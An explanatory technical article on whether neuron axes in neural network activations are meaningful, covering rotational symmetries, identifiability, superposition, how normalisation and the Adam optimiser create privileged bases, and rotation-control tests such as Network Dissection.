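# Identifying interpretable features in neural network activations when the basis can be rotated

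## Activations, axes and rotations

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the activation vector. A layer with 768 neurons turns every input into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with each neuron's number as one coordinate. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes each neuron as a unit vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. These unit vectors are the layer's axes, and together they form a basis, a set of directions that defines the coordinates of every point in the space.

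Researchers want to split the activation vector into features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a dog in the picture" or "the text is in French". The usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) spell out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. For example, in word embeddings (vectors that represent words), the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" gives a gender direction. If features with directions W₁, W₂, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + ….

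The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three options: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the last. They objected to the first because "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features. Rotating the axes turns one pair into the other.

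### Rotating a layer without changing the network

A rotation is a change of basis by an orthogonal matrix Q, a square matrix for which QᵀQ is the identity. It preserves all lengths and angles. Orthogonal matrices also include reflections, and "rotation" here covers both.

Cut a network in two at some layer. Let f be the part that turns the input x into the activation vector, and g the part that turns the activation vector into the output. Because QᵀQ changes nothing,

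g(f(x)) = g(QᵀQ f(x)).

The right-hand side describes a second network. Its first part produces the rotated vector Q f(x), and its second part reverses the rotation with Qᵀ and then does the same computation as the original. Every activation vector differs between the two networks, but their outputs are the same for every input, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

The correction often adds nothing to the network. If the next step multiplies the activation vector by a weight matrix W, we can replace W with WQᵀ, and the rotated network has the same shape as the original. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the simplest case, a two-layer network with no nonlinear steps. Its output W₂W₁x equals W₂O⁻¹OW₁x for any orthogonal matrix O, so a single neuron in the middle could represent any feature.

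A network with nonlinear steps can still be rotated without changing what it computes, as long as the rotation is undone before each nonlinear step and reapplied afterwards. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, consists of blocks that read from and write to a shared running vector, the residual stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes such a block as W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinear step. If a rotation Q replaces x by Qx, W_in by W_inQᵀ and W_out by QW_out, then Q cancels before σ and returns after it, so the whole stream is rotated but the computation is unchanged. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates large language models in this way so that they can run on 4-bit numbers. The output of σ itself generally can't be rotated like this, because σ usually acts on each neuron separately and no ordinary layer of the same design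 would produce the rotated output. The rotations a real network permits therefore depend on its architecture.

### Two features turned by 45 degrees

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its input has two features, a and b, each either absent (0) or present (1). In the first version of the network, neuron 1's activation is a and neuron 2's is b. In the second version, the activations are rotated by 45 degrees, so neuron 1's activation is (a − b)/√2 and neuron 2's is (a + b)/√2.

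| Input | Original neurons (1, 2) | Rotated neurons (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Only a | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Only b | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

After the rotation, neither neuron on its own tracks a single feature. Neuron 2 responds to either feature and most strongly to both. Neuron 1 rises with a, falls with b, and is zero when both features are present or both are absent. The layer has still lost no information, because a can be recovered by adding the two rotated values and dividing by √2, and b by subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2. The four points still form a square with sides of length 1, but it now stands on a corner.

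The same thing happens in trained models. In the blog post *Disentanglement != Axis Alignment*, Yordan Hristov trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses data into a short noisy code and reconstructs the data from it. Each image showed an ellipse at one of 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions. Over ten training runs, the grid of positions consistently formed a square in the code, but the square was often rotated relative to the axes. When it was, moving along one axis of the code shifted the ellipse both horizontally and vertically, while moving along a side of the square shifted it in only one of those directions.

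### Independent, axis-aligned, interpretable

It is easy to run together three properties that the 45-degree picture pulls apart.

Two features are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, that is, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). This depends on the inputs, not on how the layer stores the features. A representation is axis-aligned if the layer stores each feature along one coordinate axis. A feature is interpretable if a person can recognise what it stands for.

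Rotating a layer's activations breaks the alignment between factors and coordinates but leaves the factors independent of each other. If a and b are two fair coin flips, they stay independent however the layer encodes them. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of scores for separated representations, presents a thought experiment in which a perfect code, with one factor per coordinate, is rotated. The factors stay independent, but the code gets lower marks on existing scores. Factors can also be aligned with coordinates without being independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) gives the example of foot size and body height, which are distinct but correlated properties. A network could give each its own neuron, and the two neurons' activations would be correlated.

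Independence alone does not determine the axes either. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) describes a case in which x₁ and x₂ are independent and so are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Two independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables of equal variance behave this way, and their statistics cannot show which pair is the original. In the coin-flip example, by contrast, the rotated neurons are uncorrelated but still dependent, because when neuron 1 reads 0.71, neuron 2 must also read 0.71. This dependence gives a clue to where the original axes lay.

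People can interpret the gender direction in word embeddings, although no single neuron represents it. A network may also use quantities for which nobody has a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and treats human interpretability as a property that only some concepts have.

A feature may need more than one axis. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) requires only that each factor, such as colour or position, have its own subspace, which may span several dimensions. Identifying a feature that does so means looking for a group of axes.

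### The ladder of ambiguity

A model is identifiable to the extent that its observable behaviour determines its internals. In general, a model is identifiable up to an equivalence relation ~ if any two parameter settings θ and θ′ that yield the same distribution of outputs satisfy θ ~ θ′ (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024, *All or None*). "Identifiable up to a rotation" therefore means that the data and the assumptions determine the internals except for a rotation.

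Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, handle such ambiguity by treating a conclusion as safe if it is the same for every model in the equivalent set. Rotation preserves the distance between two activation vectors, so that distance is safe to report, but "neuron 12 detects dogs" is not, because it can stop being true after a rotation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for methods that show the whole equivalent set rather than one arbitrary member of it.

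The ambiguity comes in degrees. Write h for the activation vector in one model and h′ for its counterpart in an equivalent one.

**Any invertible map.** Here h′ = φ(h), where φ can be any invertible map, including a nonlinear one. An interpreter can then conclude little more than that the layer distinguishes certain inputs. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) swapped parts of a network's transformed activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network implemented a given algorithm. With sufficiently flexible maps, language models with random, untrained weights passed this test 100% of the time on a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name. They also prove that, under reasonable assumptions, such maps can match any network to any algorithm.

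**A linear map** relates the activations by h′ = Mh, where M is an invertible matrix. It keeps straight lines straight and parallel directions parallel, so an interpreter can still conclude that a weighted sum of neurons reads off a feature. It can change angles and lengths, so the interpreter can't conclude that two features lie at right angles. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) showed that a large family of models is identifiable up to such a map. In a language model, this freedom arises because predictions depend on dot products between a vector for the context and a vector for each candidate word. Multiplying the context vector by M and the word vectors by (M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every dot product unchanged. Marconato and colleagues show that two models with identical predictions and vectors of the same dimension can differ only by such an M if the vectors of at least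 one model span the whole space.

If the basis can only be rotated, so that h′ = Qh, then lengths, angles and distances carry meaning because rotation preserves them. An interpreter can say how similar the layer makes two inputs, how many dimensions the activations occupy, and whether two known feature directions are perpendicular, but can't attach a meaning to any one neuron. The linear case can always be reduced to this one by whitening, a linear transformation that makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. If h and h′ = Ah are both white, both covariances are the identity, so AAᵀ is also the identity and A is a rotation.

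When features are identified up to a signed permutation and scale, the axes are fixed as lines, but their order, units and positive direction are not. Whitening also fixes the scale. An interpreter can now speak of individual features. *σ-PCA* (2023) explains that this remaining ambiguity is harmless because changes of sign, scale and order leave each source whole, whereas a leftover rotation is harmful because it mixes the sources with one another. For example, whether a coordinate for horizontal position runs from left to right or from right to left is only a convention.

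Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, measured how far real models are from these ideals. They looked for the best map between the representations of two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Reordering the neurons left an average error of 0.219 times the diameter of the space. Allowing a rotation and one overall scale factor reduced the error to 0.150, and allowing any linear map reduced it to 0.131. The copies therefore match considerably better after a rotation and rescaling than they do neuron by neuron, though even the best linear map leaves a sizeable error.

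### Agreement between runs and recovery of the truth

Two training runs may agree with each other and both be wrong, so Nelson and colleagues use separate terms for agreement and correctness. A representation is statistically identifiable if every run that reaches the best possible loss yields the same representation, up to a stated type of change and a small error. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the underlying factors that generated the data.

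Principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance in turn, can return the same axes every time without recovering the original measurements. For example, if foot size and body height are both scaled to variance 1, the axes it finds in every large sample of people are the sum and the difference of the two measurements. These axes are rotated 45 degrees from those of foot size and height.

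Closing this gap requires further assumptions. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that data generated from independent factors can be explained equally well by a second set of factors that are mixtures of the first. A method that uses only the data cannot tell which set is true, so it must fail to recover at least one of them. The result also holds for non-Gaussian factors. It does not rule out methods that assume something about the factors or how they produce the data, but any claim to have found the "true" features then depends on those assumptions. Xi and Bloem-Reddy add that talk of recovering the factors presupposes that they are objectively real.

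### More features than dimensions

The discussion so far assumes that there are at least as many axes as features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a tiny network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

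No rotation can align all five directions of the pentagon with axes, because rotation keeps neighboring directions 72 degrees apart and a plane has only two axes. More generally, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that feature directions can all be perpendicular only if the represented features do not outnumber the dimensions. When they do, the task is to find a larger set of directions instead of rotating the axes. Sparse autoencoders are designed for this task. They rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

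Researchers do not yet know how common superposition is in large language models. These models have many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues caution that such neurons do not prove superposition. In the 45-degree picture, for example, both rotated neurons respond to both features, even though two features in two dimensions do not require superposition.

### The practical question

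A layer has a privileged basis if the architecture or training method treats its axes differently from rotated ones, for example by applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues regard this as the minimum requirement for asking what a neuron means. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons, but does not guarantee that they will.

Many common measurements can't show whether the individual axes of an activation space are meaningful. *Representation Learning Through Latent Canonicalizations* (2020) notes that any rotation of a code leaves its factors equally easy to decode, so a high decoding score isn't evidence for the particular axes used to compute it. Rotation also leaves reconstruction error and the similarity between pairs of activation vectors unchanged. Evidence for the axes has to come from a measurement that treats each coordinate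 separately and changes when the axes are rotated.

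## Checking which rotations the network's design and training allow

Before testing whether a layer's axes mean anything, an interpreter needs to know which other axes would have worked equally well. This depends partly on the architecture, since a change of basis leaves the network's output the same if the neighbouring weights can undo it. It also depends on training, because the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, can favour some axes even when the architecture makes them all equivalent.

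### Layers that apply a function to each neuron

Many layers apply the same nonlinear function σ to every neuron separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give a test for such layers. Suppose an invertible matrix A changes the basis just before σ. The network can compensate if some invertible matrix B has the same effect just after σ, that is, if

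σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x,

because the next layer can then cancel B by multiplying its weights by B⁻¹.

Doubling a neuron's input passes this test, since ReLU(2x) = 2 ReLU(x) and the next layer can halve the matching weights. Reordering the neurons also passes, but a 45-degree rotation fails. ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0), so Bσ(x) is the same for both vectors, whatever B is. Rotating the vectors first gives (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). These results differ, so no B can match both.

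Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only matrices permitted for ReLU are reorderings and positive rescalings, alone or combined. For the sigmoid, which squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, only reorderings are permitted. They also prove that, conversely, the matrices permitted for ReLU are enough to determine where the neuron axes lie, because the axes form the only finite set of lines that every permitted matrix maps onto itself.

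One experiment tested the result on a small image classifier. It applied a random matrix just before one of the network's ReLU steps, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The later layers recovered much more of the lost accuracy when the matrix was permitted than when it was a random rotation.

ReLU also permits one operation that changes the number of neurons. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that ReLU(x) = ReLU(αx) + ReLU((1 − α)x) for any α between 0 and 1, so two neurons carrying, say, 30% and 70% of the activation can replace one. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, permits only reordering the neurons. None of these operations mixes different neurons.

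Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, are far less restrictive. A head computes a query vector for one word and a key vector for another, and their dot product determines how strongly the first attends to the second. As with the context and word vectors of a language model, any invertible linear map can be applied to the queries without changing the dot products, provided the keys are changed to match. The architecture therefore doesn't single out the individual coordinates of a query. Theus and colleagues work with the product of the query and key weights, which stays the same under any such change. Some models add biases to the queries and keys or normalise them, which limits the maps that can be applied.

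### The residual stream and its normalisation steps

Whether the residual stream can be rotated usually depends on how the activations are normalised between the stream and each block. Without normalisation, the stream would be even freer to rotate, because every block reads from it and writes to it through linear maps.

RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, divides the activation vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. A rotated vector Qx is as long as x, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. The order does matter for the gains, because they stretch individual axes. However, no nonlinear step comes between the gains and the next weight matrix W, so one can multiply them into W and delete them from the normalisation step without changing the model's outputs.

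*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer prepared in this way allows any rotation of its residual stream. The same rotation must apply to the whole stream, from the embedding that turns words into vectors to the final output matrix, because each block adds its output to the sum of all earlier outputs.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, has one more step. It first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them, so that (3, 1), for example, becomes (1, −1). In matrix form, it multiplies the vector by

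M = I − (1/D)11ᵀ,

where D is the number of coordinates and 1 is the vector of all ones. This removes whatever part of the activation vector points in the all-ones direction. A rotation commutes with M only if it keeps the all-ones direction on its own line, so LayerNorm singles out one direction and leaves the other D − 1 dimensions free to rotate among themselves. The special direction is not a neuron's axis. It makes the same angle with all of them.

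Adjusting the weights removes even this restriction. Every block discards the all-ones component before reading the stream, so keeping the blocks from writing it doesn't change the model's output. Ashkboos and colleagues do this by multiplying M, the matrix that subtracts the mean, into each block's output weights and into the embedding. LayerNorm then reduces to RMSNorm, and the converted model allows any rotation.

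*KroQuant* (2026) compares normalising activations directly with rotating them, normalising, and rotating back. With RMSNorm, the largest discrepancy was 0.0000017, which is rounding error. With LayerNorm, without this preparation, it was 0.92. A researcher who rotates a LayerNorm model without converting it first will damage the model and could mistake the damage for evidence that its axes matter.

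| Where the activations are | Changes of basis that the neighbouring weights can undo |
|---|---|
| At a sigmoid or GELU | Reordering |
| At a ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| Between two linear maps | Any invertible map |
| Queries and keys in a plain attention head | Any invertible map, with its inverse transpose on the other side |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded in | Any rotation, the same one throughout |
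| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains folded in | Rotations that keep the all-ones direction on its own line; any rotation after conversion to RMSNorm |

### Outliers in the residual stream

By this analysis, no single coordinate of a residual stream should stand out. If nothing in a model's design or training favors a particular basis, a large feature should spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each, or about 1/36 in a stream of 1,280 coordinates.

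In large trained transformers, however, Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates took values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these outliers lay along individual axes. They studied a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream, and counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. Over a test batch of about 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates that produced outliers.

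They wanted a measure that did not depend on an arbitrary threshold, and chose kurtosis. For the coordinates x of a single activation vector, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / (E[(x − μ)²])².

Extreme values raise the fourth power far more than the square, so a few outliers make the kurtosis large. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The researchers argued that a stream without a privileged basis should too, because each of its features points in a random direction. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent Gaussian draws, and adding several features together gives another Gaussian.

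A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, since features with Gaussian activations would also produce it. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3. After a fixed random rotation, their kurtosis was almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails were specific to the model's original axes.

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the heavy tails, so the researchers replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that had one gain for the whole vector. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

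Another suggestion was based on the limited precision of numbers stored in computers. Adding a very large number to a very small one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The researchers tested this by rotating the trained RMSNorm model's weights. The loss rose only slightly from its baseline of about 3.02, by much less than it varied between training runs with different random seeds.

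They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation everywhere, while the other used a different rotation for every read and write, so that no two layers worked in the same basis. Both learned about as well as the original, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. But in the model with one shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared when the researchers looked at the activations in the basis the blocks computed in. In the model with separate rotations, only small tails appeared. The layers seem to build up the outliers together, which they can do only when they share a basis.

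That left the optimiser, Adam, as the strongest remaining operation that treated coordinates separately. The researchers tentatively blamed it but said another mechanism might be responsible.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Training computes a gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step proportional to −g. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Adam therefore changes weights with small gradients about as much as weights with large ones.

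Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). At the first step each average contains just this one gradient, so Adam divides 3 by 3 and 1 by 1 and decreases both weights by the step size. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again decreases both coordinates by the step size. Rotated back into the original coordinates, that step decreases the first weight by 1.41 times the step size and leaves the second unchanged. SGD would move the weights in the ratio 3 to 1 in either coordinate system.

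Adam breaks rotational symmetry because it squares each coordinate of the gradient. Squaring (3, 1) and then rotating it by 45° gives (5.66, 7.07), while rotating and then squaring gives (2, 8). For a rotation Q and gradient g, Q(g ⊙ g) generally differs from (Qg) ⊙ (Qg), where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. An optimiser is rotation-equivariant if rotating the whole problem rotates its path and changes nothing else. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) proves that SGD has this property and that Adam doesn't. Adam is still equivariant to reordering the coordinates. It is also equivariant to flipping their signs, because squaring removes the sign.

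This shows only that Adam could produce special coordinates. To test directly whether it does, researchers can change the optimiser and keep everything else the same. *S2D* (2026) describes one such comparison, in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 in models trained with Adam and stayed much lower in models trained with SGD. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a fuller version on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They included a new optimiser, OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's calculation to the rotated gradient, and rotates the resulting step back. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better.

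| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the averaged gradient) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The OrthoAdam result is the most informative. Changing only the basis in which Adam computes its updates was enough to remove the outliers, whereas SGD differs from Adam in many ways, including speed.

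Besides Adam, normalisation and attention also affect the kurtosis. All the models in the table used a single gain in their normalisation steps and a modified attention function that lets a head attend to nothing. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but restored LayerNorm, the kurtosis rose to 188. With RMSNorm and a separate gain for each coordinate it was 381, and with ordinary attention it was 323. In longer runs, ordinary attention mainly affected the first token of the text, where the kurtosis was 446, compared with 20 for the other tokens.

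These results qualify the 2023 process of elimination. Removing LayerNorm showed that outliers can arise without it, but LayerNorm may also be able to cause them. The data may matter too, since *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports much lower kurtosis in image-classifying transformers than in language models of similar size.

### Sorting optimisers by their symmetry

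Not every model is trained with Adam, so an interpreter may want to know whether the optimiser used to train a given model had a preferred basis. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, August 2026) gives a general criterion for models that use two weight matrices U and V only through their product UVᵀ. Replacing U and V with UQ and VQ, where Q is a rotation, leaves the product unchanged because Q cancels, so the loss can't depend on Q.

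Let G be the gradient for one of the matrices and Φ(G) the step that an optimiser takes in response. For optimisers that use only the current gradient, Singh shows that the step rotates along with the weights if and only if it has the form

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G,

where H is any matrix computed from GGᵀ. One half of this is easy to check. GGᵀ contains the dot products between the rows of G, and these do not change when G becomes GQ, so Φ(GQ) = H(GGᵀ)GQ = Φ(G)Q. It follows that no fixed nonlinear function applied entry by entry can qualify. Optimisers that remember past gradients need separate arguments, which Singh also supplies.

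Four of nine optimisers are equivariant: gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo, and "scalar-Adam", a version of Adam with one step size shared by all the weights. The other five are not: Adam, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor, and signum (which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient).

Singh tested all nine methods on recovering a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. Many matrices fit such data perfectly, so the result depends on which one the optimiser reaches. The highest error in any run of an equivariant method was 0.313, below the lowest error from the other methods, 0.337.

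But symmetry accounts for only part of that difference. Adam's average error was 0.570 and scalar-Adam's was 0.201. A version of Adam that restored the symmetry but kept different step sizes for different rows had an error of 0.461, closing about 30% of the gap. On larger matrices, signum and Shampoo no longer fitted the pattern. Recovery error therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether an optimiser is equivariant.

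In a second experiment, Singh tested the symmetry directly by training pairs of small transformers, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in each pair differed only in that one had the query and key weights of each head rotated by the same random matrix, so at the start both computed exactly the same function. Both were then trained on the same data in the same order. For comparison, Singh trained other pairs without the rotation but with a perturbation of 10⁻⁷ in the weights, to measure how far two copies would diverge from rounding errors alone.

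Adam separated the rotated twins at the first step, when their outputs differed by about 10,000 times more than those of the perturbed pair. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56% relative to the size of the matrices. Rotating a head's queries and keys together cannot change that product, so the twins had learned different attention computations rather than rotated copies of the same one. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins stayed as close as the perturbed ones. Muon's rotated twins drifted apart later, but so did its perturbed twins, which suggests that numerical instability was the cause.

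### What rotation does to training

Several studies have asked whether Adam benefits from the standard axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) rotated the gradients that went into Adam and then rotated its steps back, leaving the networks themselves unchanged. A random rotation across all the weights at once slowed training by 16% for a GPT-2 model and 96% for a vision transformer, but made little difference to ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. Rotations within smaller groups of weights did less harm, and mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron did none. That may be why Elhage and colleagues could rotate the residual stream without slowing training, since their rotations changed the basis of the activations and did not mix weights across the whole network.

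Maes and colleagues also found that Adam trained GPT-2 faster in rotated coordinates than in the model's own, so the standard axes are not the best ones for Adam. They computed the rotation from the gradients using singular value decomposition, which finds a matrix's main directions, and updated it every 200 steps.

Xie and colleagues found that Adam did worse on a randomly rotated version of GPT-2's loss than even AdaSGD, which uses a single step size for all parameters. On a simple quadratic problem with 1,000 variables, Adam's advantage shrank as they increased the rotation. Its final loss rose from 0.00002 without rotation to 0.00066 after a slight rotation and 0.00254 after the largest, while AdaSGD's was 0.00405 regardless of rotation.

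Rotation can also change the solution that training finds. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate two classes of points in a plane. With the original data, Adam learned a nonlinear boundary close to the best possible one. After they rotated the data by π/32, less than six degrees, Adam learned a straight line that was further from the best boundary than the line gradient descent found.

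The axes of a network trained with Adam affect what it learns, even where its architecture permits any rotation. Researchers interpreting the network therefore have some reason to examine the coordinates of its residual stream, and can't dismiss them as arbitrary based on the architecture alone.

### A privileged axis may hold no feature

None of this shows that a given coordinate represents something a person could recognise. The clearest case is the outlier coordinates, which stand out more than any others in the residual stream. Kaul and colleagues found that the same ones stand out whatever text the model reads, and suspect that they correspond to no meaningful property of the input. Models can also perform well without them. In a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified attention function together cut the kurtosis from 162 to 3.1 on all tokens but the first,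 while perplexity barely changed, from 16.4 to 16.3. *S2D* likewise treats the extreme sizes as mostly a by-product of optimisation, but considers the dominant directions in the weights meaningful.

A direction can also affect a model's output without lying on any axis. Guda (2026) examined residual streams relative to the output direction of the token the model was about to predict. This direction changes with the prediction, so no fixed coordinate can capture it. The output direction lay 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the activations varied most. Scrambling the high-variance directions that remained after removing the output direction changed the first generated token in 64% of prompts.

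The design of a ReLU layer gives it a privileged basis even when the weights are random, so having one isn't evidence that the network has learned features. Godfrey and colleagues therefore offer their theorem only as a possible justification for studying single neurons, and they tested it by counting how many interpretable units remain after a rotation.

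## Comparing a layer's own axes with randomly rotated ones

If most directions in the activation space respond to something recognisable, a neuron that responds to dogs is only weak evidence that the network stores "dog" on that neuron's axis. A rotation control tests for this by scoring how interpretable each neuron is, scoring randomly rotated axes in the same way, and checking whether the neurons score higher.

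### The procedure

1. Choose a score that rates one axis at a time and can change when the axes rotate. Examples are the kurtosis of the axis's values, or how well they pick out a labelled concept.
2. Run many inputs through the network, save the activation vectors and score each neuron. Reduce the scores to one number for the layer, such as their average or how many exceed a threshold.
3. Draw a random rotation Q, multiply every saved vector by it, and calculate the same number for the new coordinates. Reset anything tuned to a single axis, such as its activation threshold.
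4. Repeat step 3 with new rotations and compare the results with the neurons' number.

Applying the Gram–Schmidt procedure to a square matrix of independent Gaussian numbers turns its columns into perpendicular unit vectors. The result is a random rotation matrix Q, with every rotation equally likely. In a convolutional image network, each unit produces a map of activations across the image, and the same Q mixes the units at every position.

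The number of random rotations limits how confident we can be in the conclusion. If the neurons' axes were no more special than a randomly rotated set, they would still score higher than all R random rotations with probability 1/(R + 1), which is 1 in 11 for 10 rotations and 1 in 100 for 99.

### A worked example with kurtosis

Elhage and colleagues calculated kurtosis across the coordinates of one activation vector. This section instead uses the kurtosis of one axis's values across many inputs, which is high when the axis is usually inactive and occasionally very active.

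Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, each carrying a different feature, and the features are independent. Each feature is zero on 99% of inputs and follows a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1) on the other 1%. The fourth power of a standard Gaussian variable averages 3, so for one neuron E[x⁴] = 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 and E[x²] = 0.01. The kurtosis is 0.03/0.01² = 300, and the excess kurtosis is 297.

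A rotated axis reads a mixture y = q₁x₁ + … + q₅₁₂x₅₁₂, in which the squares of the weights add up to 1. Because the features are independent and have equal variance,

excess kurtosis of y = 297 × (q₁⁴ + … + q₅₁₂⁴).

The sum in brackets is 1 if the axis lies along one feature. If the axis lies halfway between two features, both weights are 1/√2 and the sum is 1/2. For a random axis in n dimensions, the sum averages 3/(n + 2), which is 3/514 here, so the excess kurtosis is about 1.7.

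| Axis | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Along one feature | 300 |
| 30 degrees from one feature, with the rest spread thinly over the others | 170 |
| Halfway between two features | 151.5 |
| Random, 512 dimensions | 4.7 |
| Random, 4,096 dimensions | 3.2 |

A perfectly aligned axis would show a fall from 300 to 4.7 on this score. An axis 30 degrees off its feature would still show a fall from 170 to 4.7, so a large fall doesn't prove that the alignment is exact. Instead of only testing the layer's own axes, independent component analysis searches for the axes with the most non-Gaussian values.

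This test needs a large sample. Kurtosis calculated from N inputs can't exceed N, so 200 inputs could never give a value of 300.

### Network Dissection

The best-known rotation control comes from *Network Dissection*, a study of image classifiers. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted to know why single units so often seem to detect something meaningful. One possibility was that most directions in activation space are meaningful, so units are too. The other was that meaningful directions are rare and training lines them up with the units. If most directions are meaningful, a rotation should change which concepts the axes detect but not how many.

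Szegedy and colleagues had reported that random combinations of high-level units were as interpretable as the units themselves, and this was the default view at the time.

Bau and colleagues built a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. People had outlined most of the objects and parts pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images, and marks the regions above that level. It then compares the marked regions with the labelled regions for each concept, using

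overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of them.

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04, which is a low bar. For example, if a unit marks 100 pixels, the concept covers 400, and they share 30, the overlap is 30/470, or 0.064, and the unit passes. A unit that passes for several concepts counts only for the best match. The layer's score is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so ten dog detectors add only one to the score.

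They applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise scenes. After a random rotation, 80% fewer concepts had a detector. They also rotated the axes gradually, using fractional powers Q^α from α = 0 (no rotation) to α = 1 (the full rotation), and the number of concepts with a detector fell as the rotation grew. The result contradicts the view that most directions are about equally meaningful.

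The count depends on the accuracy of the automatic labels, so human raters checked them. In the layer used for the rotation test, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, so a rotation test there would have been much harder to interpret.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Both networks lost many detectors. The scene network lost more, but it also had more before the rotation.

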